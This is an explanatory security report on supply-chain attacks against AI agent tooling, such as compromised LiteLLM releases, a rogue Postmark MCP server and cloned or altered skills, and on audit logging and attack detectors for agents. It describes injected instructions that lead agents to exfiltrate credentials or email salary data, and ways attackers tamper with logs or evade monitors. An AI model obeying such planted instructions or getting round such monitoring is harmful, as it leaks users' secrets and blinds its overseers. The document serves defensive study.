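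The October malware exploited this arrangement by copying provider keys out of the gateway's database. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* notes of the March release that a compromise of the gateway exposes a company's dealings with all its model providers. But the malware also ran on developers' laptops and build servers that had only installed the package, where the damage depended on what else was on the machine.

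Attackers can take over a gateway without a malicious release. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan by Wiz of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways reachable from the internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no key. Wiz also found a flaw that could let someone with access to the gateway run code with full control of the server, and perhaps reach the company's wider cloud account.

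The gateway's logs can also expose secrets. On 18 March, six days before the first malicious release, LiteLLM reported a bug that could copy API keys from users' requests into spending records and monitoring data. Anyone allowed to read those records could read the keys.

A shared gateway has a security advantage because the company can replace three provider keys in one place, instead of thirty across ten applications, and set spending limits there. This advantage holds only if the company can still trust the gateway when it needs to replace the keys.

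### The fake Postmark server

An attack in September 2025 used an MCP server called postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through Postmark, a service that sends email for other companies' applications. Someone with no connection to Postmark had published the server on npm, the main catalogue of JavaScript packages. It worked as advertised, but Postmark says version 1.0.16 began secretly blind-copying users' emails to an outside address.

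Postmark says the rogue package's author "built trust over 15 versions". ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. Two days of frequent updates are little evidence of reliability, but a user who looked only at the version number might have thought the package was far more established.

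Koi Security, a company that studies software supply chains, discovered the change. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, appeared on 26 September, nine days after the malicious version. The package disappeared from npm after Koi contacted its developer, according to The Stack, but this did not remove it from users' machines. Paubox, an email security company, reports 1,643 downloads in total. Neither Postmark nor Koi has said how many people lost emails.

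An agent's own log would probably have been little help. The agent called a tool to send a message to a particular person, and the tool sent it, but the server's code added another recipient after receiving the call. Postmark instead told users to check their email logs, where the unexpected address could appear. The case shows why it is useful to compare what an agent asked for with what the outside service did.

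### Cloned skills

In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described a larger campaign on skills.sh, a public catalogue of skills run by the cloud company Vercel. Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that secures AI agents, found the campaign. Attackers copied existing skills and published them under similar names. The copies were harmless at first, but once enough people had installed them, the attackers added instructions for agents to collect and send out passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets.

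One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. One person can account for several of these by installing related skills or the same skill on several machines. The total also doesn't show how many installs came before the malicious change, or how many of those users later received it. Zenity could not say how many people the attack had harmed, so TechRadar's headline about "more victims than ever" goes beyond the evidence, though the number of installs is still a good reason for concern.

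Zenity also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills and hundreds of empty packages whose names someone had apparently reserved for later attacks. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills Zenity identified. Existing users still had to delete their own copies, so a company needed to know which skills its agents had installed. TechRadar does not mention any log that revealed the campaign or helped measure the damage.

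### A skill whose package never changed

In June 2026, 26,000 agents were reported to have installed a skill whose instructions later changed. The skill was a researchers' demonstration. According to Antipov (2026), in *26 000 ИИ-агентов скачали «полезный инструмент»*, the security company AIR created it to test how far people trusted such packages. AIR presented it as a way to build a web page with Google Stitch, a design tool.

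AIR submitted the skill to a GitHub collection of 156 skills. The collection had about 36,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. The maintainers accepted the skill within days, so it benefited from the project's established reputation. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to people in marketing, design and sales.

The skill told agents to get installation instructions from a website that AIR owned. At first, the site redirected visitors to Google's genuine documentation. Once the skill had spread, AIR replaced the redirect with instructions to download and run a script. The script only reported the user's email address to AIR, but a criminal could have used the same method to steal files.

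Scanners from Cisco and Nvidia, and those connected to skills.sh, had judged the skill safe. They examined the files in the package but did not open the web page the skill sent the agent to. Scanning the package again after the change would have given the same result, because AIR had altered only the website.

The figure of 26,000 is AIR's own estimate, and nobody has independently confirmed it. Antipov describes it as a number of installations, but AIR based it partly on the email addresses it had collected, so it may be closer to the number of agents that followed the altered instructions. AIR ended its announcement by promoting its managed catalogue of skills, and this commercial interest is a reason to doubt the number more than the method. Anyone could check the method by changing a page that a skill tells agents to read.

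### Downloads, installations and victims

| Case | What users trusted | What changed | Time until removal | Reported reach | Publicly confirmed victims | Useful records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | An established package | New versions, uploaded with stolen credentials | 2 h 32 min (PyPI) or about 40 min (LiteLLM) | 119,000 downloads | One company, by its own account | Build logs listing package versions |
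| LiteLLM, October 2026 | The same package and its Docker images | A new version from the official pipeline | 1 h 44 min on PyPI; 2 h 34 min for Docker | 49,000 downloads | None | Surviving records of the attacker's actions on GitHub |
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | A package using Postmark's name | Hidden copying of emails, added in a later version | Unclear; malware entry after 9 days | 1,643 downloads | None named | Email logs |
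| Cloned skills, August 2026 | Copies of known skills | Instructions to steal secrets, added later | Not reported | 1.7 million installs for one family | None named | None reported |
| AIR's skill, June 2026 | A skill in a popular collection | A web page outside the package | Demonstration | 26,000 agents (AIR's estimate) | None; the script collected email addresses | The addresses AIR received |

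Download counts can overstate or understate the number of people affected. One company's automated builds may download the same package hundreds of times in a morning, and each download adds to the total. In LiteLLM 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the file that runs the gateway, so someone who installed the package but never loaded that file may have escaped infection. But a single download onto a shared server could expose many people's credentials.

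Estimates of affected organisations come closer to measuring harm, but they still count exposed organisations, which is far from counting confirmed victims. For the March attack, the threat intelligence company SOCRadar reconstructed a figure of more than 2,500 exposed organisations. CurrentStack's *When the LLM Gateway Is Compromised* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models, linked a cyberattack on it to the LiteLLM compromise.

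The number of victims surely lies between one and the number of exposed organisations, but that range is too wide to be very useful. Companies have little reason to announce a breach that nobody else has noticed, and some may not know which of several leaks gave an attacker their password.

### Approval covers only what someone checked

Installing an approved package often lets its publisher keep sending new content that nobody has approved. In the LiteLLM and Postmark cases, this content arrived as a new version under the same name. With Trivy and the October Docker images, a label that users already relied on began pointing to different content. AIR changed a page that the approval did not cover.

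The simplest response is to specify an exact version, which is called pinning. An agent pinned to postmark-mcp 1.0.15 would not have received version 1.0.16. But on some services, the owner of a version label can point it to different code. PyPI therefore recommends a lock file, which lists the hash of every package, including packages that other packages bring in. The installer calculates the hash of each file it receives and stops if it doesn't match the one listed. For code on GitHub, PyPI advises using the hash of a specific commit instead of a version label. LiteLLM's pipeline would have avoided the altered Trivy labels if it had used commit hashes.

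A matching hash shows that the content has not changed, but the content may have been unsafe from the start. Someone who first pinned LiteLLM on the afternoon of 21 October could have recorded the hash of the malware, and the installer would then have accepted the malware every time.

Pinning can also keep a known flaw in place. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier, or a later release that it had verified. It later disclosed a flaw in versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 that let attackers send commands to the gateway's database. A user who pinned version 1.82.6 and then stopped updating would have avoided the malware but kept this flaw. Pinning therefore works only if someone regularly reviews new versions and updates the pin.

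### Waiting before an update

PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes an installer ignore packages published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have blocked both LiteLLM releases, since PyPI quarantined each within three hours. It would also have blocked a malicious version of telnyx, another package that attackers compromised in March, since PyPI quarantined that version after 3 hours and 42 minutes. It would have helped less with postmark-mcp, because the public malware entry appeared nine days after the malicious version.

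Cooldowns depend on somebody else finding the problem during the wait. A user discovered the March attack on LiteLLM after installing it immediately, which crashed their computer. If everyone had waited, there would have been no crash to reveal the attack. Outside researchers also scan new packages on PyPI, so cooldowns don't depend entirely on early users. Urgent security fixes need an exception, and an attacker might disguise malware as an urgent fix.

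### Renewed approval

The host could ask for approval again whenever the content of a skill or MCP tool changes. When a person approves the content, the host would store a hash of it. Before each use, the host would hash the current content and, if the two hashes differ, block the skill or tool until someone has reviewed the change. For an MCP server on someone else's computer, the host can hash the tool descriptions that the server sends but not the code that it runs, so the server's behaviour could still change without triggering a review.

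In AIR's demonstration, the skill's own files never changed, so c would also have to include the web page. Web pages often change for harmless reasons, and people asked to approve every change may stop reading the requests. A host could instead give the agent a saved copy of the approved page. This would work for installation instructions but not for information that must be current, such as today's exchange rate.

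Antipov recommends rechecking linked pages when they change and limiting what each skill can access. A skill for designing web pages, for example, does not need a company's cloud credentials. Hashes and renewed approval depend on somebody recognising a malicious change, but limiting access would reduce the damage even if the reviewer missed it.

### What incident reports leave out

Public reports cover only attacks that somebody found, and luck played a part in some discoveries. If the March malware had not exhausted a computer's memory, it might have gone unnoticed for longer. An attacker who changed a less popular package, or stole credentials without using them, might never appear in a report. The cases show that these methods work against real users, but they cannot establish what share of packages or skills is malicious. The detection times above probably understate how long detection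 takes, because they leave out attacks that nobody has found yet.

Much of the evidence comes from security companies, many of which sell protection against the attacks they describe. In *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, Neely (2026) raises this concern about the technical analysis of the October malware and notes that the two-hour exposure was LiteLLM's own figure. Several sources support the main facts of that case, and LiteLLM's admissions about the unrevoked key and the relaxed approval rule are more credible because they embarrass the company. The accounts of the cloned skills and AIR's demonstration depend much more on a single company's research.

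Neely asks whether a company hit by such a release could list the systems that used it and the keys it would need to change. Many probably could not, and those companies may never discover that they were victims, in which case their losses will be missing from the public record.

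## What to log and how to protect the log

A company can list the sessions that read a poisoned page, or the systems that ran a bad release, only if it recorded them at the time. Recording every tool call may not be enough. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that reads a GitHub issue containing hidden instructions, opens a file of cloud credentials and sends the contents to an outside address. The log contains all these calls but doesn't connect the file being opened to the message that followed. Each call looks normal on its own, and the theft goes unnoticed for days.

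### Where to take the record

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026. It classifies logging methods by where they take the record, what it contains and which software captures it.

A logging method can record a whole run, a single call or the communication between components. When the travel agent books a trip to Berlin, a record of the run would group the search, the installation of the library and the booking under one task. A record of a single call would contain the search terms and the returned page. A record of communication would follow the request from the host, through the client, to the search server. Many methods record more than one of these, but Wang and colleagues found that they cover communication least consistently. A log of both ends of an exchange also needs a way to establish that the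 two entries belong together.

Most of the logs covered in the survey contain inputs and results, measurements such as time and token counts, and some context about which agent was acting. Far fewer contain the agent's stated reasoning or the permissions that applied. Software can observe a tool's result directly, but it can log a permission decision only if developers design the system to expose it. Otherwise, a later analyst can only guess what the decision was. One method in the survey, Watson, reconstructs an agent's probable reasoning from its inputs and outputs, which gives investigators a hypothesis but no direct evidence.

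Most methods put the logging code inside the agent's own software. Fewer capture traffic at a boundary, such as a tool, a gateway or the operating system. Boundary methods cover components without their own logging code, but their records usually lack the user's task and the text the model read. Only a few methods combine both approaches.

What a log can record depends on where it is taken. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to email salary information to an outside address. Software wrapped around the email tool can read the recipient's address but not the invitation. A gateway at the email service receives a valid credential and an outside address, which could equally come from a legitimate request.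 Only the software that runs the agent can connect the email to the invitation, and it will miss any call that another agent makes without going through it. The paper uses the example to compare places where a system could block the email, but logs taken in those places would have the same gaps.

| Capture point | Records best | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own software | The task, the text the model read and the order of calls | What a tool's code does after it receives a call |
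| A wrapper around one tool | Exact arguments and results | The earlier text that led to the call; calls that bypass the wrapper |
| A gateway in front of services | Calls from many agents, with credentials and permission decisions | The user's task and the model's context; calls that bypass the gateway |
| The operating system | Files, processes and network connections, including those of local tools | The purpose of each action; events on other people's servers |

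The level of detail matters too. The agent's own log would not have shown the hidden recipient that the fake Postmark server added. If the server ran on the user's machine, a log of network connections would also have looked normal, because a connection to Postmark was expected. A monitor that read the message before encryption could have recorded the extra address. AgentSight, one of the systems in the survey, monitors agents at that point using eBPF, a facility for running small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel.

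Operating system monitoring can also miss activity. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) used eBPF to check whether their test attacks had worked. They found that a monitor attached to one process can miss that process's child processes, and that programs in a Docker container start under a different parent process. They had to add rules to follow both.

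### A minimum record for one outside call

Surapani and colleagues list what an audit log should contain, including the task, inputs, outputs, policy decisions and the chain of people and agents whose authority the call used. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, give a similar list, with more emphasis on where the input came from and which extensions the agent used. Both lists come from reasoning about design, and neither paper tests which fields investigators actually need. Together with the attacks already described, they suggest ten fields for each outside call:

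1. the time;
2. the session;
3. the identity of the service;
4. the tool's version and a hash of its description;
5. the arguments;
6. the response;
7. the credential used;
8. the permission decision;
9. a link to the content that prompted the call;
10. a link to the action that followed.

The log should identify a service by its address and, where possible, its publisher, since the publisher of postmark-mcp had no connection to Postmark. It should include both a version and a hash because a server's developer can edit a tool's description without changing the version number. For the credential, an identifier such as "card-7" is enough for the company to know which key to replace, and it is useless to a thief.

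The log entry for a permission decision should record the rule or person that allowed the call and any limits. In another example from Surapani and colleagues, an agent charges $847 for a flight to Tokyo. Its authority is limited to $1,500, that destination and that day. If the log recorded only "approved", a reader could not tell whether a charge of $1,600 had broken the terms.

The software should log each tool call before sending it and log the response when it arrives. With only the second entry, a tool that crashes the agent could leave no trace. The link between a call and the action that follows it has to go in the later entry, because that action isn't known when the earlier entry is written and a well-protected log doesn't allow changes to old entries. An index can then list the links in both directions.

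### OpenPort's audit events

OpenPort is a specification for a gateway that a company puts between AI agents and its own application. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires the gateway to record an event whether it allows a request, denies it, or tries to carry it out and fails. Recording denials is useful because an attacker's early attempts may fail. For requests without a valid key, the gateway may keep only total counts, so that an attacker cannot flood the log with junk.

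Their sample event, dated 15 February 2026, records an agent's request to delete a financial transaction permanently and at once. The gateway does not allow immediate execution, so it saves the request as a draft for a person to review. The event contains identifiers for the application, key, request and draft, along with an internet address, the type of action and the risk level, "high". Its status is "denied", which could mislead a hurried reader, because the gateway denied only immediate execution and the draft is still waiting for approval.

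The event does not identify the transaction, so an investigator would have to use the draft's identifier to find the full request. If someone approves the draft, the record of the deletion must refer to that draft so that an investigator can connect the request, the approval and the effect. The event also does not explain why the agent requested the deletion, because the gateway belongs to the service and never receives the agent's conversation. If a web page prompted the request, the page would appear only in the agent's own log.

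### OpenTelemetry's conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open project that defines common names for monitoring data, so tools from different companies can read the same records. Its basic record is a span, which describes one operation, and related spans form a trace. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a span for a model call must name the operation and the provider, and must include a conversation identifier if one is available.

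Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, software should record prompts, answers, standing instructions and tool definitions only if the operator opts in. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal data, and recommends leaving out tool definitions by default because they can be large. A company could therefore follow the conventions and have records of models and token counts, but not the text of the page that misled its agent.

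Under the conventions, the recorded provider name reflects the logging software's "best knowledge" and may be wrong when a request passes through an intermediary. An investigator should not treat it as proof of who answered, especially if the company uses a router.

| Field | OpenPort's audit event | OpenTelemetry's span for a model call |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Time of the event | Start and end times |
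| Session | Request identifier, if the client sends one | Conversation identifier, when available |
| Service identity | Implied, since the gateway serves one application | Provider; server address recommended |
| Tool version and description hash | Tool name only | Full definitions, if switched on |
| Arguments | Short summary; the draft has the full request | In the messages, if switched on |
| Response | Outcome; a separate execution record has the result | In the messages, if switched on |
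| Credential used | Identifiers for the key and application | No field |
| Permission decision | Outcome, reason and approver | No field |
| Content that prompted the call | No field | Full conversation, if switched on, without marking the relevant part |
| Action that followed | Draft and execution identifiers | Tool call identifier, if messages are switched on |

OpenPort covers authority better, and OpenTelemetry covers content better, probably because OpenPort governs access to an application while OpenTelemetry grew out of performance monitoring. A company could use both and add the missing hash itself.

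OpenTelemetry has other conventions for running tools and for Model Context Protocol (MCP) requests. Its *MCP* page lists fields for the request type, the protocol version and the address of any resource. A change to the MCP documentation describes how a client can put a trace identifier in a tool call's metadata. If the server copies this identifier into its own log, an investigator can match the two records, even though the protocol has no session to link them. pkg.go.dev's *mcp* (2026) documents software that joins client and server records in this way. A malicious server can ignore the identifier or write a false record under it, so the client's log still has to be complete enough to use alone.

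These conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that version 1.37 renamed the provider field, version 1.38 added details of tool calls and version 1.39 added MCP. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) notes that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June and had made no official release from it by 21 August. OpenTelemetry tells developers of older logging software to keep using the old names by default. A company may therefore have both sets of names in its logs, and a search for the new names would miss records that use the old ones.

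### Tracing a bad booking

Suppose the travel agent keeps the minimum record. It finds the blog post about a hotel discount, installs the suggested library and uses it to book a room. When the traveller arrives in Berlin, the hotel has no reservation, and the company's card statement lists a charge of €480. The three log entries below are invented, and their hashes are shortened.

| | Entry 17 | Entry 18 | Entry 19 |
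|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 09:14:05 | 09:14:31 | 09:15:10 |
| Session | trip-204 | trip-204 | trip-204 |
| Service and tool | Web server, fetch_page | Agent's computer, run_command | Agent's computer, run_command |
| Version and description hash | 2.3, a91c | 1.8, 77e0 | 1.8, 77e0 |
| Arguments | Address of the blog post | Install discount library 0.4 | Use the library to book three nights |
| Response | Page text saved, hash 5be2 | Installed, file hash c40d | "Booked, €310" |
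| Credential | None | None | card-7 |
| Permission | Automatic, read only | Automatic, installations allowed | User approved up to €350 |
| Prompted by | Search results, entry 16 | Blog post, entry 17 | Installed library, entry 18 |

The investigator starts with the card statement, searches the log for card-7 around the time of the charge, and finds entry 19. The user had approved up to €350, so the charge exceeded the limit. The €310 price in the response is only what the library printed. The library's own requests to the discount service are missing because the agent's software recorded only the command and its output. A log of network traffic might contain those requests.

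Entry 18 identifies the library and records the hash of its file. If the publisher has since replaced version 0.4 with a harmless file, the hashes will differ and the investigator will know to look for the original elsewhere. Entry 17 contains the blog post that recommended the library. Entry 16 would show which search led the agent to the post.

The "prompted by" row requires some judgement. The host can record that the blog post was in the model's context before the installation, but so was the rest of the conversation. Here the evidence is strong because the library's name appears in the post and nowhere earlier in the log. The connection would be harder to establish if the post had only made a false claim about the hotel's quality. The investigator could run the task several times with and without the post, but a difference in results would only be statistical evidence. The model's explanation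 might help, but a model misled by a web page may also give a misleading account of its reasons.

The company can then search for other sessions with the same page, library or file hash. It should replace card-7, but that may not be enough. Entry 18 lists no credential because the installation did not need one, but the new code could have read any key stored on the computer. To decide which keys to replace, the company also needs a list of what the library could access.

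### Full text or hashes

If entry 17 had contained only the page's hash, the investigator could have downloaded the blog post again and compared hashes to see whether it had changed. If it had, the hash wouldn't show what was different, and the attacker would have had a strong reason to delete the incriminating sentence. A hash can authenticate a copy found elsewhere, such as in a web archive, but nobody can reconstruct the page from it.

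Storing the full text also lets a company search its old logs for an instruction. If researchers discover that attackers have been planting a particular sentence, the company can search for it directly, whereas with only hashes it would need an exact copy of every page that contained the sentence. Many pages include a date, an advertisement or a visitor count, and changing any one of these changes the whole hash.

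Hashes work better for things that should rarely change, such as tool descriptions and package files. An unexpected new hash for a tool description is a useful warning in itself. The company should still keep one copy of each version so that somebody can read what changed.

The log should link each of an agent's memories to its source text, as well as storing a hash, because the software that manages memory may rewrite a planted sentence when saving it. Chen and colleagues recommend saving each memory with a record of the user's request, the step that produced the memory and the authority for saving it. An investigator could use the link to the source text to find a planted memory even if its wording had changed.

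Full text takes more space to store, but much of that space goes to repeated copies of the same text, because a model normally receives the whole conversation again with each call. If a session has 50 calls and each adds 20 kilobytes of text, saving the full conversation every time takes 20 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 25,500 kilobytes, or 25.5 megabytes. Saving each new piece once takes one megabyte. At 10,000 sessions a day, the daily total is 10 gigabytes instead of 255.

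A company can get most of this saving by storing each distinct text once, filed under its hash, and putting only the hash in the log entry. An investigator can then list exactly what the model received at each step. Large tool definitions also take little storage per session, since thousands of sessions may use the same one.

### Secrets, personal data and retention

A log that records full text may contain passwords, private emails and customers' records. Li and colleagues list logs among the places where deployed agents leak access tokens, and in March a bug in LiteLLM copied users' API keys into its spending records. Surapani and colleagues point out that a complete log is itself a valuable target.

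OpenPort forbids credentials in audit events and tells developers to keep the details short. For example, after exporting a set of transactions, the gateway should log how many rows it exported, but not their contents. When it hides a sensitive field, it should record the field's name without its value. An investigator can then tell missing information from information removed on purpose.

The best time to remove secrets is before the software writes the log entry, because every copy of the entry would otherwise contain them. Known fields such as passwords are easy to remove, but a filter may miss a key that someone has pasted into the middle of an email. A broader filter may delete part of the planted instruction that an investigator needs.

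The agent should not be able to read its own security log, since an attacker who controlled the agent could then read it too. OpenPort requires this separation. Pirch and colleagues found much weaker separation in four open-source agents that run on a user's own machine and can install other people's skills. A malicious skill could read another skill's private log in all three agents where the test applied, and one user could obtain another's data in all four.

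Zhu and colleagues suggest keeping detailed debugging logs apart from the permanent security record, with different rules about who can read each. This would also let a company keep short entries for a long time and delete full text sooner. The deletion date matters because some attacks take months to appear. An attacker first used LiteLLM's leaked master key 136 days after it leaked, so a company that deleted everything after 90 days would have already lost the record of the leak.

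To save space, Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping full provenance for high-risk actions and summaries for low-risk ones. Following this literally could destroy important evidence. If a blog post causes an agent to make a bad hotel payment, the log would keep only a summary of the post, because reading it counts as low-risk. A safer rule would be to keep all text for a few weeks, then only the text that high-risk actions link back to. This still fails if somebody later discovers an attack route that the links did not capture.

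Deleting text while keeping its hash doesn't always protect privacy. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer making a billion guesses a second could recover one from its hash in about ten seconds. The software can prevent this by adding a long random value to the phone number before hashing it, and deleting that value along with the number. But identical texts then have different hashes, so investigators can no longer match them by hash. The software can still use ordinary hashes for public web pages and tool descriptions.

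### Who can change the log

Most agents of the kind Pirch and colleagues studied write their logs to an ordinary file, which a malicious skill or tool can overwrite. The researchers tested whether someone sending messages to each of four agents could change its log, and counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of three attempts. The attack worked on OpenClaw, on IronClaw, whose developers had made security a priority, and on NemoClaw, the only one of the four with even partial protection for its logs. It failed on Nanobot, perhaps because the researchers had switched on its optional sandbox.

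Pirch and colleagues recommend that only the software running the agent be allowed to write to the log, and that the log be kept in append-only storage, which accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. Linux can mark an ordinary file as append-only. This would stop a skill with normal permissions from changing old entries, but an attacker with administrator rights can remove the mark.

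### Hash chains

A hash chain makes changes to old entries detectable. Each entry gets a hash that depends on its own contents and on the previous hash:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, H is the hash function and || joins two pieces of data. The first entry uses an agreed starting value instead of a previous hash. As with signed responses, the software must put each entry into a standard form before hashing it.

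Suppose an attacker deletes the library's name from the blog post in entry 17. Anyone who recalculates h_17 will get a different value from the stored one. If the attacker replaces the stored value as well, the check will fail at entry 18, because h_18 depends on the old h_17. Deleting or reordering entries in the middle breaks the chain in the same way.

If the log stores the blog post separately and the entry contains only its hash, the company can later delete the post without breaking the chain. The chain would still prove which hash the log contained. The company could note in the entry that it had deleted the text on schedule, because otherwise an investigator could not tell a routine deletion from an attacker's.

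### Copies outside the attacker's reach

An attacker who controls the whole log can change entry 17 and then recalculate every later hash, which makes the new chain consistent. For a million short entries, this would take an ordinary computer seconds. An attacker can also remove the last entries without recalculating anything, because a chain that ends at entry 16 is as valid as one that ends at entry 19.

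To detect either change, the company has to keep some information about the log where the attacker cannot reach it. One option is to store an anchor on a separate system, containing the latest hash, the number of entries and the time. If the company has anchored h_19 and the attacker rewrites entry 17, the recalculated h_19 will not match the anchored copy. If the attacker removes the last three entries, the log will have fewer entries than the number stored in the anchor.

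An anchor protects only the entries written before it. If the company saves one every ten minutes, at 09:10 and 09:20, an attacker who takes control at 09:16 can remove all three entries in the example without contradicting the 09:10 anchor. The company could save an extra anchor before each payment or installation. It should also treat a missing anchor as a warning, because an attacker may stop the logging software instead of changing its records.

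The anchor reveals that somebody changed the log, but it cannot restore the original. For that, the company needs to send a full copy to another system as the agent works. Zhu and colleagues recommend sending events to an external store, such as write-once storage. The agent's credentials, and preferably those of the people who run it, should not allow deletions there. LiteLLM's October attacker, for example, deleted some of the pipeline's records.

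Zhu and colleagues also mention Merkle trees, which combine hashes in pairs until a single hash covers the whole log. An outside auditor with that hash can check one entry in a log of a million using about 20 other hashes, without reading the remaining entries, which is useful when they contain other customers' data.

### False entries in an intact log

A hash chain with outside copies can show that an entry has not changed since the software wrote it, but not that the entry was true when written. In the example, the library printed "Booked, €310", and the log preserved that false message. Without a signature from the provider, the log will also preserve an answer that a router has changed, without revealing the change. An attacker who controls the logging software can invent entries, and the chain will protect them as well as it protects genuine ones.

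Signatures have a similar limit. Surapani and colleagues distinguish between proving that an action was approved with someone's key and proving that the person intended its actual effect. In the example, a signed approval would confirm that the traveller had approved a hotel booking of up to €350, but not that they had agreed to run an unknown library or pay €480.

Li and colleagues warn that text from an attacker can also distort records and may remain in storage that agents use in later sessions. In a plain text log, a response containing line breaks could look like several entries, which is one reason to use a structured format. If a company asks a language model to review its logs, that model will also read any instructions planted in them, so it should have no tools it could use to carry them out.

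The best check on a false entry is a record kept by someone the attacker does not control. The hotel's reservation system contains no booking, and the card company's statement lists €480. Neither record shows what the agent did, but together they contradict entry 19. The investigator can then follow the links in the log back to the library and the blog post.

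## Tests of whether logs reveal attacks

In the Berlin example, the investigator discovers the false booking only after the traveller has arrived, but the log could have helped sooner. The agent's software writes each call to the log before sending it, so a program reading entry 18 could have refused to install the discount library. Once the library had run, an alarm within minutes might have led the company to block card-7 before anyone charged it again. Even after the card statement arrived, an investigator could use the log to find other sessions that had read the same blog post.

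Logging can stop an attack only if a person or program reads the entry in time, detects the danger and can block the call. A monitor that emails the security team doesn't stop the installation, though it can limit the damage if somebody responds. Searching for other affected systems may be worthwhile even months later.

Faster alarms tend to be less accurate because the monitor has less evidence. *ShieldNet* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a detector that reads a tool's network traffic while the tool is running. The detector examines a fixed number of recent events at a time, such as connections and requests for web addresses.

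| Events examined at a time | Attacks caught | Harmless runs with a false alarm | Average delay after the attack finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 2.9% | 5.8 seconds |
| 50 | 99.6% | 10.1% | 2.7 seconds |
| 30 | 99.7% | 16.5% | 0.4 seconds |

On average, even the fastest setting raised its alarm just after the attack had finished. An operator could then shut off the tool before its next call, but the data might already have been stolen.

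### Three defences against a malicious router

Liu and colleagues compared three defences that a router's customer can use without the provider's help. A policy gate blocks any command that downloads from a website, or installs a package, missing from the customer's approved lists. Anomaly screening scores each returned tool call on features such as risky commands and unusual arguments, and flags high scores. The third defence is an append-only log. Crosley reports these results:

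| Defence | Replaced commands | Replaced packages | Attacks made only under chosen conditions | False alarms | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% | Upkeep of the approved lists |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% | Review of flagged calls |
| Append-only log | None blocked or flagged | None blocked or flagged | None blocked or flagged | None | About 1.26 KB per entry |

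The gate blocked ten of 1,000 harmless commands, all downloads from mirror sites missing from the approved list. With false alarms limited to 1%, anomaly screening caught 43.5% of replaced commands and almost none of the replaced packages. Crosley gives no processing time for the gate or the screening.

The gate's perfect score is partly due to the choice of attacks. The researchers generated the samples with their own scripts, and every malicious sample broke a rule that the gate enforced. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* tested a wider mix of forged calls and found that a similar list gave only partial protection. Results on known attacks may also not hold against attackers who adapt. The gate stopped no attacks in a simple test where the attacker knew how the gate worked.

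The log caught no attacks, but it supplied information that the other defences could not. It stores each request and response, the router's address, details of the encrypted connection and a hash of the response. Xie and colleagues point out that checks on a router's answers cannot protect secrets in the requests. A router that copied a key and returned the answer unaltered would therefore have passed both the gate and the screening. If a company later learned that a router had been stealing keys, it could use the log to list the sessions that used the router and replace the keys they contained.

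A million entries of 1.26 kilobytes would take up only 1.26 gigabytes. Entries from long agent conversations would probably be much larger.

### Fixed rules and trained detectors

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, tested whether software can recognise an attack in the records of a whole session. They collected 4,047 sessions of an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, some harmless and others containing one of 17 kinds of attack. For each session they kept the agent's own records, which included the tool descriptions, the user's prompt and the transcript. They also kept kernel records, which list the requests that programs make to the operating system, such as to open a file or connect to a network.

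One study scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen attacked session as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Falco, a common set of fixed rules for Linux servers, scored about 0.57. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, Suricata, which applies fixed rules to network traffic, raised no false alarms but caught only about 3% of malicious tools. Its rules look for known attacks on ordinary software, and an agent's tool can steal data without using any of those attacks.

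Trained detectors did better. King and colleagues tested them on attack families left out of the training data. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.750 with kernel records and 0.850 with both kinds of record. A small Llama model trained only on kernel records scored 0.922.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) used 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had changed a tool's arguments, its results or both. A detector that had only the tool names, response lengths and a short hash of the arguments scored 0.640. The same kind of detector scored 0.917 when it could use the text of the arguments and responses. A company that follows OpenTelemetry's default and leaves this text out of its logs would therefore lack most of the information the detector needs.

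XGBoost had the best AUROC in this test, 0.975. It caught 92.7% of attacked sessions and raised false alarms on 7.1% of harmless ones. On a second dataset, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, it caught 64.3% and raised false alarms on 27.4%. Zavrak's detectors need a complete session, so they can help with an audit or an investigation but cannot block a call.

Detectors can also learn accidental features of the test data. When the same tasks appeared in the training and test data, the score of Zavrak's weaker detector rose from 0.640 to 0.898, apparently because it had learned which tools went with which tasks. All the attacked sessions came from one model and the harmless ones from eight, so the better detectors may have partly recognised that model's style. King and colleagues found a similar problem when they moved their detectors to a different agent. One detector's score fell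 to 0.662 because it had relied on the number of temporary files, which the new agent's software rarely created. A company should therefore test a detector on its own agents before relying on a published score.

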